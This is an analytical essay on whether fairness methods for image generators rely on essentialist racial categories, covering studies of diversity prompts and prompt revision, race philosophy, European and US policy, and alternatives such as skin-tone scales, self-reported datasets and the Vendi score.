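Their benchmark, DoFaiR, has 756 entries, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each lists a historical event, a role in it, the groups that took part and the most common group. GPT-4o proposed the events and roles, software retrieved Wikipedia passages about them, and GPT-4o used the passages to label the groups. Two people checked 130 entries and judged about 93 per cent of the labels correct.

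For each entry, the researchers asked for a picture of the faces of representative participants, then repeated the request with one of two instructions. The first asked for people "from diverse gender / racial groups", naming race or gender as appropriate. The second added that anyone could have the role, regardless of gender or of skin colour and race. The FairFace classifier labelled the faces.

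An example shows how the two main measures work. Suppose that everyone in an event was white and that the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people. The picture is right about five of FairFace's seven groups, since it correctly includes white people and correctly leaves out four other groups. Its accuracy is therefore 5/7, or 71 per cent. The other measure, diversity divergence, compares the number of groups:

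(groups in the picture − groups in the event) ÷ 7

Here the divergence is (3 − 1)/7, or 29 per cent, and zero is the ideal. Divergence ignores which groups appear, so a picture with only Black people would score zero even though it would show everyone as the wrong race.

The table gives the results for DALL-E 3. For the last two rows, a language model first read the Wikipedia passages and added the relevant facts to the prompt.

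| Prompt | Race: accuracy (%) | Race: divergence (%) | Gender: accuracy (%) | Gender: divergence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 64.9 | 19.0 | 78.4 | 5.2 |
| Diverse groups | 56.6 | 28.4 | 71.7 | 21.3 |
| Anyone can have the role | 56.4 | 31.0 | 69.7 | 21.1 |
| Diverse groups, with facts | 68.6 | 15.0 | 77.5 | 8.5 |
| Anyone can have the role, with facts | 69.5 | 14.4 | 79.3 | 0.9 |

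Wan and colleagues report that, overall, divergence rose by 181.66 per cent and accuracy fell by 11.03 per cent. The first figure is the average of four relative increases, and gender accounts for most of it. Gender divergence roughly quadrupled from a low starting point, while racial divergence rose by 50 per cent under one instruction and 63 per cent under the other. The racial increase amounts to less than one extra group, out of seven, in the average picture.

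The 11.03 per cent figure is harder to reconstruct. It exactly matches the relative fall in gender accuracy under the second instruction. Averaging all four falls in accuracy in the table gives 11.4 per cent, so the difference hardly matters. A more serious problem is that the table may contain a copying error, because the published gender scores for DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion under the first instruction are identical on all four of the study's measures. But DALL-E 3's scores under the second instruction are similar, so the average is probably not far off.

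DALL-E 3 did badly on race even without a diversity instruction, producing pictures with more racial groups than the events had. Urman and colleagues report that OpenAI's programming interface automatically revised every DALL-E 3 prompt, so OpenAI had probably revised the "no instruction" prompts too. If so, Wan and colleagues measured the effect of adding a second diversity instruction to a system that already had one. Classifier errors also inflate the baseline, because a white participant whom FairFace labels Latino counts as an extra group.

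None of this undermines the comparison between rows, and the last two rows are the most useful part of the study. When the prompt included the facts, racial accuracy rose above its original level, even with the diversity instruction still in place. A diversity instruction therefore doesn't have to produce historically false images if the system also has information about when the instruction applies.

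### What revision adds to the name of a country

The September 2026 study by Urman and colleagues is about national and cultural settings, not race or faces, and it covers everything that prompt revision adds, whether or not the purpose was diversity. It is relevant to the charge because it tests whether naming a group of people introduces a stereotype, and whether that stereotype comes from the language model or the image model.

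The researchers wrote 280 short English prompts about everyday subjects such as housing, work, religion and policing. They submitted each prompt without a place name, and then in 31 versions that named a place, such as "a living room in Italy" written in Italian. The versions covered 15 languages, and some countries appeared in more than one language. In total, there were 8,960 prompts. The researchers collected the revised prompts from DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT Image 1.5 in April 2026.

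Their markedness score measures how far naming a place moves the revised prompt from the one the system writes when no place is named. They turned both texts into embeddings and calculated

markedness = 1 − cos(no place, place)

The score is zero when the embeddings point in the same direction. The United States had the lowest average in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, and the United Kingdom had the next lowest. Finland (in Finnish) reached 0.47 in DALL-E 3, and Middle Eastern and North African countries also scored high. So when users don't name a country, the systems' descriptions are closest to the ones they write for the United States. A description of a Moroccan wedding should differ from one of a wedding with no country named, so a high score isn't necessarily a fault.

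The flattening score is meant to catch the fault. The researchers listed the words that revision inserted for each place and found the ones that were common there but rare elsewhere. They then averaged two fractions:

flattening = (prevalence + spread) ÷ 2

Prevalence is the share of the inserted vocabulary that is distinctive in this way. Spread is the share of prompts that received at least one of the ten most distinctive words. If a fifth of the words inserted for Finland were distinctive, and 252 of its 280 prompts received at least one of the top ten, the score would be the average of 0.20 and 0.90, or 0.55.

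Finland had about the highest flattening score in the study (in Swedish, on GPT Image 1.5). "Snow", "pine" and "birch" turned up in its prompts about advertising and politics. All three Swiss versions scored above 0.48, with "alps" and "chalet" in the prompts. The worst cases were thus two rich European countries, and Romania was among the least flattened, although Urman and colleagues present flattening as something that happens to non-Western and non-Anglophone places. Markedness fits their description better.

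The added words were often clichés, such as pyramids and sphinxes for Egypt and sombreros and mariachi bands for Mexico. DALL-E 3's description of an Australian opposition politician included the Sydney Opera House and a koala.

To test whether such words change the pictures, the researchers used two open models that don't revise prompts, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. Using the same settings, they gave each model both the original prompts and GPT Image 1.5's revisions for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. A third model described the pictures, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

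Revised prompts gave more marked pictures for all four countries in Flux and for three in SDXL. The exception was India, where SDXL already drew heavily marked scenes from the original prompts. Average flattening rose from 0.75 to 0.86 in SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 in Flux. (Some individual scores exceed 1, so the researchers seem to have added the two fractions here instead of averaging them.)

Any extra detail might raise these scores, so individual words in the descriptions are more persuasive evidence. With Flux, the word "jack", as in Union Jack, appeared in 12 per cent of descriptions of British scenes before the prompts were revised and 40 per cent afterwards. Deserts appeared in none of the Australian scenes before revision and 14 per cent afterwards.

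This is good evidence that prompt revision can add stereotypes that the image model would not have added itself, but it comes from one company's revisions of English prompts about four countries. In a smaller test on Switzerland, revision similarly added fondue and lederhosen. The whole audit covers only OpenAI and Google, partly because xAI stopped returning its revised prompts in about March 2026.

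A few of the distinctive words concern ethnicity. Six of DALL-E 3's top ten for China were names of ethnic groups that the Chinese state recognises: "han", "uighur", "hui", "zhuang", "manchu" and "tibetan". The other two systems had no ethnic names in their top ten for China. The most likely explanation is that ChatGPT's instruction to diversify people affected DALL-E 3's results, and that the language model used categories suited to the country. FairFace would have classified nearly all of these people as East Asian.

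### A race word compared with a race classifier

The Chinese example shows one way in which prompt revision relies less on a typology than a classifier does. Every target in Shen's loss is one of four classes. A prompt can contain any description, including "mixed-race" or "with a Turkish father and a German mother", and the categories can change from one request to the next. Prompt revision therefore doesn't need the fixed-kinds assumption.

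Urman and colleagues report that DALL-E 3 revised the prompt "a family" to describe a picnic with an East Asian mother, a "Caucasian" father, a Black girl, a South Asian boy and a Middle Eastern toddler. "Caucasian" was Blumenbach's term. Families can form by adoption or remarriage, but the description leaves out the most obvious child for this couple, one with both East Asian and European ancestry. The language model that revised the prompt seems to have given each of the five family members a different racial or ethnic label.

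The readable-face assumption is also weaker in a prompt. A classifier in a loss rejects faces it can't recognise, but when a prompt describes a man as Latino, nothing checks whether he looks Latino to anyone. Companies reintroduce that check when they measure whether their intervention worked, as OpenAI did when it counted faces with FairFace's categories. Even without the check, image models may still generate faces that are easy to classify by race. When Datta and colleagues asked models for Hispanic faces, a classifier could almost always distinguish them from the white ones.

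As for typical forms, a word gives no reward for a face that is more clearly Black than the last one. The model draws on whatever it has learned from pictures with similar captions, which may be varied or stereotyped. But many diffusion models also amplify the prompt. In each round of noise removal, the program estimates the noise with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference:

ε = ε(no prompt) + w × (ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt))

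At w = 1 there is no exaggeration, but Wan and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion at its default of 7.5. High values favour pictures that clearly match the prompt, much as Shen's loss favours faces that are easy to classify. The amplification applies to the whole prompt, so it strengthens "doctor" and "park" as well as "Black". Researchers could measure its effect on race by generating the same people at several values of w and checking whether variation within each group shrinks as w rises.

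Words look worse than classifiers on the explanatory assumption. Shen's method discourages changes outside the face, but a word in a prompt affects the whole scene and can change clothes, houses and landscapes as well as the face. OpenAI's picture of an elderly Japanese man also had a new background, though we can't tell from one pair of pictures how often that happens. Urman's experiment shows the same effect for countries on a larger scale. Nobody seems to have run it for race, although the researchers point out that their method would work for descriptions of race or gender.

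### The order against "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It criticises the Gemini episode without naming Google, describing a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order lets federal agencies buy only large language models that follow two principles: "truth-seeking", which includes historical accuracy, and "ideological neutrality", which rules out manipulating answers in favour of diversity, equity and inclusion. It doesn't stop companies from selling other models to the public.

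In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts and to ask suppliers for documents such as system cards and rules on acceptable use.

The order's effect on image generators is unclear. The order defines a large language model as one that answers in natural language, which seems to exclude a model that only makes pictures, even though pictures are the order's main example. The definition could cover a chatbot that rewrites prompts for an image model. Suppliers can satisfy part of the neutrality principle by disclosing their instructions, so a company might be able to keep a diversity instruction if it makes the instruction public. OpenAI reported racial balance four months before the order and left it out of the two cards from 2026. The timing is consistent with the order causing the omission, but those cards are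 mostly about blocking harmful pictures and don't link the omission to federal policy.

The order's objection is that diversity instructions distort the truth. This differs from the charge that they essentialise race, and either can apply to a system without the other. A picture of a Black Founding Father is false, but it need not suggest that races are natural kinds. A picture of a modern hospital staffed by one textbook example of each race might teach viewers that they are, without contradicting any historical record. The objection also has little force for a prompt such as "a doctor", which has no single correct answer. If accuracy there means matching the actual workforce, an all-white set of doctors is inaccurate too.

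Wan and colleagues restored much of the historical accuracy lost to diversity prompts by adding facts to the prompt, including racial labels. To measure accuracy, they had to classify participants in events from many periods and cultures using FairFace's seven racial categories, which come partly from the modern American census.

OpenAI's test for historical mistakes has a similar problem. Its examples include the founding fathers, who were particular men whose appearance is on record, but also "A stereotypical Indian person", for which OpenAI expected no variation in the attributes it measured. India has more than a billion people, and many from its north-eastern states would probably count as East or Southeast Asian in FairFace's scheme. The prompt does ask for a stereotype, but OpenAI included it among cases where it considered "historical and realistic depictions" to be uniform.

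## Can categories be used for fairness without essentialism?

OpenAI had to sort the people in DALL-E 3's images by race before it could report that 90 per cent of them were white. Anyone who objects to the sorting has to explain how else the company could have measured this.

### The case for keeping the categories

A landlord who turns away an applicant for being Black acts on an impression of her race, formed from her looks, accent or name, much as an employer might act on a photograph. Researchers measuring how often this happens have to record that impression, or something close to it.

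Leaving race out of the records doesn't stop people or software from treating races differently. COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, did not take race as an input. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica still found that the program wrongly rated Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. ProPublica could compare the two groups because a Florida sheriff's office had recorded each defendant's race.

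Without such labels, even a large gap is easy to miss. Suppose a face-recognition program fails on 2 per cent of the people in a group that makes up four-fifths of its users, and on 22 per cent of everyone else. Its overall error rate is 6 per cent, and no one could tell from that figure alone that the program fails eleven times as often on people outside the larger group.

A group can also be real without being a natural kind. Brewer compares races with borders and money, which exist because people collectively maintain them but still determine where someone may live and what they can buy. Brewer therefore opposes eliminativism, the proposal to give up the concept of race. People who drop the concept but leave the institutions in place lose a way to describe what those institutions do. They also take away a source of solidarity from those who have found it in a racial identity, as anti-colonial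 movements did.

This is a good defence of measurement, provided researchers measure the right thing. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna and colleagues point out that "race" covers several measurements, which can give different results for the same person. Before 1960, for example, American census interviewers judged people's race, but since then people have mostly reported their own. The first two columns below condense a table that Hanna and colleagues adapted from the sociologist Wendy Roth. The last column extends the table to generated pictures.

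| Meaning of "race" | What it suits | Does a generated face have it? |
|---|---|---|
| The race a person identifies with or ticks on a form | Voting, social networks, disease rates | No |
| The race a person thinks others see | Perceived discrimination | No |
| The race others see at first glance | Racial profiling, discrimination in public | Yes, once somebody looks |
| The race others infer from accent, language or surname | Discrimination at work and in housing | Not from the picture alone |
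| Physical features such as skin colour | Discrimination, economic inequality | Yes |

Pictures capture only a small part of what race is for real people. Hanna and colleagues warn researchers who label images not to reduce race to physical features, and they note that a computer-vision system can use only those features.

### From counting faces to making them

An auditor takes the faces as given and can ask viewers how each one looks to them without knowing what makes a face look Black. If she puts a face in the wrong group, her count is slightly off, but the face doesn't change, whereas in the training method of Shen and colleagues the label alters the face itself.

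The same error therefore has different consequences for audits and generators. Suppose viewers recognise only 60 per cent of a country's Black citizens as Black from a photograph. An audit of photographs would miss the other 40 per cent, but an auditor who knew this could correct the total. A generator trained to produce faces that viewers recognise as Black would tend to leave out people who look like that 40 per cent, however many Black faces it produced.

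Hanna and colleagues make a related distinction between reporting a system's results separately for each group, which is descriptive, and equalising a statistic across groups, which sets an ideal. They accept the first more readily. They object that the second treats groups as interchangeable and ignores the hierarchy between them. A target of 25% for each of Shen's four classes would be an example, since it is the same for white people as for groups that have faced discrimination.

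Defenders of fairness fine-tuning can reply that an image generator must have some default for what people look like. Without fine-tuning, Stable Diffusion depicts electrical repairers as white men. A developer who refuses to use racial categories leaves that default in place and has no way to notice it.

I think the reply succeeds, but it doesn't justify everything Shen's method does. It justifies choosing a mix of perceived races and checking whether viewers see that mix. It gives no reason to prefer a face that 99 per cent of viewers would call Black to one that 60 per cent would. A developer could also let people classify themselves, for instance by training on photographs of people who call themselves Black, and accept whatever range of faces they have.

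### Groups inferred from segregation

In *Racial categories in machine learning*, Benthall and Haynes argue that software that ignores race reproduces racial inequality, while software that uses racial labels helps entrench the categories on which that inequality depends. They trace both problems to a cycle in which people assign one another to races, then live, study and work apart on that basis. This separation leads to unequal outcomes, which make the races look like real divisions. They propose finding the separated groups directly, without asking anyone's race.

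Sociologists commonly measure residential segregation with the dissimilarity index:

D = ½ Σᵢ |wᵢ/W − bᵢ/B|

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of white and Black residents in neighbourhood i, and W and B are the totals for the city. If three neighbourhoods contain 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the white residents and 10, 20 and 70 per cent of the Black residents, the differences are 0.6, 0 and 0.6, so D is 0.6. An even spread would score 0 and complete separation 1.

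The index can be computed only after someone has sorted the residents by race. Benthall and Haynes start instead with a list of yes-or-no facts about each person's appearance, class and national origin. They add up the lists for each neighbourhood, scale the totals, and use principal component analysis to find the combination of traits that varies most between neighbourhoods. They then score each resident on that combination and use a cut-off to divide residents into groups that a fairness method can protect. A second version uses pairs of people connected in a social network instead of neighbourhoods.

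If dark skin, poverty and foreign birth occur together across a city's neighbourhoods, a resident with all three will score high. If the neighbourhoods later mix, the combination and the groups will change. Benthall and Haynes had not built or tested the method. They acknowledge that its groups might not match any recognised race, but think a mismatch could reveal discrimination that nobody had named.

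Hanna and colleagues agree with the diagnosis but call it "a grave error" to replace race with race-like groups. People sort one another by race whatever an algorithm finds, so a measure that leaves race out does not address the problem. Groups inferred from housing may also make little sense in a study of courts, schools or employers. And people will probably read the new groups as races, as customers of genetic testing companies treat ancestry estimates as statements about their race.

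Hanna and colleagues have the better argument on measurement. A rich dark-skinned man and a poor one might fall into different inferred groups, although a police officer who stops drivers for being Black could stop both. The cut-off between groups would also turn a continuous score into separate classes, as anthropologists did with the cephalic index. Benthall and Haynes are right, though, that the groups worth protecting differ between places and change over time. They also want every racial label to come with a record of who assigned it, when and in what circumstances. FairFace's labels have no such record.

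A method that classifies people by social facts as well as appearance can't easily be applied to generated people, who have no neighbours, income or friends. The software would have only their appearance to use, so it would again infer race from the face.

### What theories of race permit

Philosophers disagree about whether races exist, and several of their theories give the face some role. Haslanger proposed in *Gender and Race* (2000) that a group is "racialized" in a society when three conditions hold. First, people observe or imagine that its members have certain bodily features, and take these as evidence of ancestry from a particular region. Second, the society's prevailing ideas treat the features as a reason for the members to hold a subordinate or privileged position. Third, being seen and treated this way helps to keep the members in that position.

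The definition mentions bodies only as something other people react to. Members of a group needn't look alike, or even have the features others imagine they have. Membership also depends on the society. Haslanger notes that Brazilians and Americans classify different people as "Black", and that Americans once racialized the Irish and the Italians.

On this theory, a generated face has no race, because a picture holds no social position. It can only have features that would mark a real person as a member of a race in some society. A developer who accepts the theory can still count faces by those features, but has to name the society and can't treat one look as the correct one for a race. The theory also gives developers a reason to want pictures of Black surgeons and white cleaners, because these show the bodily markers without the social positions that racism attaches to them.

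In *Janus-Faced Race* (2021), Hochman keeps the idea of racialized groups but denies that they are races. He defines them as groups that people mistakenly believe to be biological races. He argues that purely social definitions of race include too many groups. For example, Scottish law bound coalminers to their employers from 1606. Other people stereotyped the miners, and the miners' children generally inherited their condition, so at least one social definition would count them as a race. The example doesn't count against Haslanger's definition, which requires supposed signs of ancestry from a region.

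On another view, people acquire a race when others confer that status on them. Hochman replies that, by the same reasoning, women hanged for witchcraft really were witches. He thinks anti-racist policies are no weaker if races are a myth, because affirmative action and reparations can be directed at racialized groups.

Kaplan (2024), in *Race and Racialized Populations*, gives up an earlier belief in socially constructed races and sides with Hochman. Kaplan contrasts cocktail parties, which are cocktail parties partly because people think of them that way, with witches, since accusing a woman of witchcraft never gave her magical powers. Kaplan adds that although race isn't biological, biological facts can help someone guess which race a society will assign to a person, which is roughly what a good race classifier does.

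The witch comparison also helps separate measuring from generating. A historian can use court records to count the people convicted of witchcraft in colonial New England without believing in witches. An illustrator asked to draw a witch, however, will probably rely on the myth and draw a pointed hat. The parallel isn't exact, because people whom others see as Black do exist, and they vary greatly. A generator can learn from photographs of them, but there is a danger that it will learn a racial face type instead.

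Kaplan makes an exception for identities that people have reclaimed. "Black pride" may create a real social group based on shared history and experience rather than false beliefs about biology. No face classifier can detect membership in such a group, so a balanced count of faces doesn't show that the group is represented.

Brewer keeps the word "race" and tries to explain why the categories seem so solid. He calls race a "regulatory kind". Institutions apply a classification procedure to a social category, such as one from the census, then use the results to justify the category. FairFace's path from a census list to a trained classifier resembles the start of this loop. Developers complete the loop if they take the classifier's success as proof that the races were in the faces all along. Training the next classifier on generated portraits, as *HoloFair* partly did, could reinforce it further.

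Hardimon defends a "minimalist" theory of race, which seems the most compatible with face-based categories. It treats races as biological but without essences, and defines a race in part as a group that differs from others "as a group" in patterns of visible features. Kaplan objects that such thin definitions don't fully capture what people have meant by race. Even if Hardimon is right, a pattern across a group doesn't show which group a particular face belongs to or make the most distinctive face the best example.

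So a developer can accept any of these theories and still record how viewers are likely to perceive a face, but none of the theories supports a training loss that treats ambiguous faces as failures.

### Do pictures teach essentialism?

A developer could reject essentialism and still spread it, if viewers learned it from the generated images. Psychologists have found that even small changes in wording can encourage essentialist thinking. In 1999 Susan Gelman and Gail Heyman told five- and seven-year-olds about people with particular habits. Some children heard that a girl "is a carrot-eater", and others heard that she eats carrots whenever she can. The children who heard the noun expected the habit to be more stable.

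In 2012, Marjorie Rhodes, Sarah-Jane Leslie and Christina Tworek showed four-year-olds and adults a picture book about Zarpies, an invented people who varied in sex, race and age. Some participants heard generic statements, such as "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs". Others heard the same fact about a single Zarpie, or about "this one". The generic statements made participants more likely to think that Zarpies shared an inherited nature. In another experiment, the researchers led some parents to believe this, and those parents used more generic statements when talking to their children about Zarpies.

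In the Zarpie experiment, the pictures were the same in every version of the book, so varied pictures did not prevent essentialism when the words encouraged it. Naming the group also had less effect than generalising about it. After fairness fine-tuning, a user who types "a doctor" gets people of several apparent races and no sentence about any race, so the experiment gives little reason to think that such pictures would teach essentialism.

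The risk seems greater when the user names a group. If someone asks for a Middle Eastern man and gets six bearded ones, like those AlDahoul and colleagues showed to viewers, the result is close to a generic statement about Middle Eastern men.

Hochman cites a 2010 study by Julie Shulman and Joshua Glasgow, which found that people who believed races exist were more likely to hold racist attitudes than people who did not. Among believers, it found no difference in those attitudes between people with a wholly biological view of race and the rest. Hochman infers that denying race altogether may work better against racism than the usual advice to explain it as social. The finding is a correlation, though, so racist attitudes might lead people to believe in race rather than the reverse. Still, it suggests that a note describing dataset labels as "socially constructed" may not make them harmless.

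The philosopher Ian Hacking described a slower process, which he called looping. Classifying people can change how they behave and understand themselves, and the classification may then have to change to fit them. One of his main examples was multiple personality, in which patients and their symptoms changed along with the diagnosis. Racial categories have changed under similar pressure. Benthall and Haynes recount that parents in interracial marriages pressed American institutions to recognise their children as mixed, and that the census began letting people choose more than one race in 2000.

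Generated pictures could become part of such a loop if people began to judge their own faces, or other people's, by the faces a model produces for their group. Brewer points out that a category can also persist without this response, because institutions keep applying it. Hacking's account describes a possible mechanism but gives no evidence that image generators trigger it.

Rhodes and colleagues measured essentialist belief but varied only the words, while AlDahoul and colleagues varied generated pictures but did not measure it. Researchers could combine the designs by showing the same generated faces with and without racial labels, then asking viewers whether members of a race share a hidden nature. Comparing varied faces with uniform ones would be especially useful, since the Zarpie experiment did not test whether uniform pictures make generic statements more persuasive.

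### How European law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act treats classifying a person differently from labelling a dataset. Since February 2025, the Act has banned systems that use biometric data to categorise individual people and infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban doesn't cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as collections of images. It also exempts some categorisation in law enforcement.

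The ban would therefore apply to a shop that used cameras to guess each customer's race, while a laboratory that labelled photographs to balance a training set could rely on the exception if it had acquired them lawfully. Classifying generated faces appears to fall outside the ban because they don't belong to real people.

The Act draws the line according to what the software does to people, regardless of whether its categories are sound. A laboratory could use the exception for a dataset that sorted everyone into "Caucasoid", "Mongoloid" and "Negroid". The Act therefore addresses systems that pick out Uyghurs in the street but gives little protection against typology in training data.

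A separate rule in the Act, as published in 2024, covers real people's sensitive data, including data on racial or ethnic origin. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, may use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. This is close to the defence of racial categories set out above, but adds the requirement to delete the data.

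The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the main deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems is now 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, puts the law's full effect in 2028. So in December 2026 the ban on categorising people already applies, but most duties for high-risk systems do not. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed extending the permission to use sensitive data for bias correction to other AI systems and models. Image generators are not usually high-risk systems, so their developers should check the amended wording instead of relying on the 2024 text.

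The preamble to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also makes the philosophical distinction explicit by stating that using the term "racial origin" does not imply accepting theories of separate human races. Legislators evidently thought they could protect people from racial discrimination without endorsing the idea of race behind it.

### Where this leaves the charge

The mildest charge against fairness methods is that they use the old racial categories. Many do, but the need for measurement justifies it.

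Whether a method needs the old assumptions depends on its design. Choosing a mix of perceived races requires only that viewers largely agree about how most faces look. Shen's single target classes and reward for confidence assume more than this, and the case for measurement justifies neither. Fair-GRPO worked without the reward for confidence but still gave each face a single racial label, so its success doesn't show whether a method could also work without single labels.

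The claim that the pictures teach essentialism remains unproven. It is more plausible for near-identical faces produced by a racial prompt than for a mixed set of doctors with no racial captions, which gives viewers little to generalise from. Generators produced such near-identical faces before anyone tried to make the generators fair.

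## What could replace racial categories in these objectives?

A developer who stops labelling faces by race still needs a number to optimise during training. Skin colour is a popular substitute because software can compute it from the pixels without assigning anyone a race.

### Skin tone

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did much to make skin tone a standard measure of fairness with *Gender Shades* (2018). They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and labelled each person's skin on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale. They then used the photographs to test commercial programs that classify faces by gender. The worst program misclassified 35 per cent of the darker-skinned women, while no program misclassified more than 1 per cent of the lighter-skinned men. Balestri recounts that the companies then updated their systems and substantially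 reduced the gap.

The Fitzpatrick scale records how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, as Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023) explain in *Beyond Skin Tone*, and was not designed to replace racial categories in fairness objectives. The types run from I, which "always burns and never tans", to VI, which never burns. The scale originally had four types, all for white people, and types for brown and dark skin were added later. Fitzpatrick regarded race as a cultural and political construct, but up to half of dermatologists now use his types to describe race or ethnicity.

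The sociologist Ellis Monk developed an alternative scale of ten shades, based on how skin looks. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), which introduces a large dataset labelled on the Monk scale, describes the Fitzpatrick types as a medical proxy rather than an accurate description of colour. In *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?*, Monk and Eyee (2024) argue that algorithms fail people with darker skin partly because developers don't know how well their scales represent the people affected.

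Software can also calculate a skin-colour angle, as IBM's researchers did for Diversity in Faces:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b* is positive for yellow and negative for blue. A common rule classes skin as light if the angle is above 28 degrees and as dark otherwise. The table applies this rule to three invented photographs of the same cheek.

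| Photograph | L* | b* | Angle | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary light | 65 | 18 | 39.8° | Light |
| Dimmer light | 58 | 18 | 24.0° | Dark |
| Warmer light | 65 | 30 | 26.6° | Dark |

Two of the three photographs put the person in the other class, although nothing about her has changed. Balestri cites experiments in which lighting, cameras and backgrounds shifted apparent skin tone by more than one step on the Monk scale. Skin tone is even harder to measure in generated pictures, because they often have cinematic lighting and there is no real person to measure again. Balestri estimated the colour of the light from the background and left out the eyes and lips, but blush on the women's cheeks still made their measured skin darker.

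The Monk scale has the same problem. *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (2026) reports that the scale's reference colours come from uncalibrated lighting. In that study, 45 people chose their own Monk tone, and their choices often differed from the computed ones. INFELM added facial structure to try to correct for lighting, but this brought race back into the measurement.

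Developers can still train models to produce a mix of skin tones. Esposito and colleagues judged their models by the "80 per cent rule", under which each group should appear at least 0.8 times as often as the favoured one. After fine-tuning on balanced pictures, Stable Diffusion 1.5 passed for dark skin, at 0.85, but not for medium skin, at 0.66. Asking for a tone in the prompt is less reliable. *TrueSkin* (2025) tested three open models with prompts that specified a skin tone and varied details such as hairstyle, clothing and background. It found that changing these details often changed the skin tone too.

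A skin-tone target doesn't assume that race can be read from a face, since nobody has to infer a group. It can also avoid assuming that people fall into fixed kinds if developers record tone as a continuous number, though the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales divide tone into classes again. The target doesn't specify the shape of noses or eyes, so it doesn't define a typical face. But for the same reason, a generator could meet the target by recolouring one face ten times.

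Balestri's results show how much a tone count can miss. The race classifier labelled almost all the people in Gemini's images white, but an auditor who looked only at average skin tone might have thought Gemini reasonably diverse. On the Monk scale, where 10 is darkest, Gemini's averages were near the middle, between 4.2 and 5.1 depending on the prompt. The average for GPT Image 1.5 was about 3.5.

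A landlord who rejects Chinese tenants may have darker skin than some of them, so a measure of how light or dark skin is would not detect the discrimination. Thong and colleagues also measure the hue of skin, from red to yellow, because groups can have the same tone but differ in hue. In a set of 70,000 face photographs, they classed fewer than 5 per cent of the people as having skin that was both dark and yellow in hue, and two generators trained on the set produced almost the same share. Adding hue describes skin colour more fully, but it probably would not help detect the landlord's discrimination, which is probably not a reaction to hue.

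Racial categories, in turn, miss differences in skin tone within each group. According to slides published by the National Academies, socioeconomic inequality by skin colour among African Americans is as large as the inequality between African Americans and white people. A generator could show Black people in a quarter of its pictures and make all of them light-skinned. Mucher and colleagues found more skin-tone variation within racial groups in Stable Diffusion 3.5 than in the other models they tested, a difference that measuring only racial shares would miss. Tone is therefore useful alongside perceived race but a poor replacement for it. Barrett et al. (2023) reviewed 50 computer-vision papers and found that many researchers had treated the two as the same thing.

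### People who describe themselves

Another option is to ask people about themselves instead of judging their faces. Alice Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI did this for the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which they described in *Nature* in 2025. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The participants were paid volunteers who reported their age, pronouns and ancestry, among other details. They can withdraw their consent later and keep the payment, and Sony will remove their pictures.

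Meta's two Casual Conversations video datasets have no race labels, but trained annotators judged the participants' skin tone. The first dataset, from 2021, has about 45,000 videos of 3,011 people in the United States, who stated their own age and gender. The second, from 2023, has 26,467 videos of 5,567 people in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, the Philippines, the United States and Vietnam. These participants could also describe such things as their language and any disability. Meta paid the participants in both datasets and obtained their consent.

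This is much better than collecting strangers' photographs from Flickr, and the detailed descriptions make for better audits. Sony's researchers found that some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, partly because their hairstyles varied more. Gender labels alone could have revealed the gap, but not this explanation.

Self-report removes the need to assume that the faces of people in the dataset reveal their group, because their answers count whether or not anyone could have guessed them. But it doesn't specify how a model should draw a group. If a woman writes that her ancestors came from South Asia, the dataset contains her answer and her picture, but not which of her features, if any, are related to that ancestry. A generator would have to learn the connection from many people, and FHIBE has an average of only 24 per country.

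A larger dataset would help with training but not with checking the results, because generated people can't report their own identities. A developer could train a classifier on the participants' answers and run it on the generated faces, but it would still infer ancestry from faces. It would also misclassify participants whose appearance doesn't match what others expect, the people the datasets were supposed to serve best.

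### Rewarding variation

The typical-form assumption is the one that a reward for variation opposes most directly. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) propose a measure of variety that needs no labels. Software gives every pair among n pictures a similarity from 0 to 1, usually by comparing their embeddings, and arranges the results in a table K with n rows and n columns. It then finds the eigenvalues λ of K/n, which add up to one and describe how the variation is spread over independent directions. The score is

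VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

If all the pictures are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If no two pictures have anything in common, the score is n, the number of pictures. We can think of the score as the effective number of different pictures.

Suppose sets A and B each contain eight faces, two from each of four racial groups. In set A, the two faces in each group are near-duplicates, with a similarity of 0.9. In set B, their similarity is 0.5. For simplicity, faces from different groups have a similarity of 0. Each group then contributes two eigenvalues, (1 + s)/8 and (1 − s)/8, where s is the similarity within the group. Set C contains eight faces from a single group, each with a similarity of 0.5 to the others.

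| Set | Shen's racial bias score | Vendi score | Vendi score if the embedding registers only race |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: four groups, near-duplicates | 0 | 4.9 | 4 |
| B: four groups, varied faces | 0 | 7.0 | 4 |
| C: one group, varied faces | 0.50 | 4.6 | 1 |

The Vendi score can distinguish A from B, which Shen's bias score can't. But the Vendi score is almost the same for A and C, even though everyone in C belongs to one group, so a developer who optimised only for variation could get a wide range of people who are all white.

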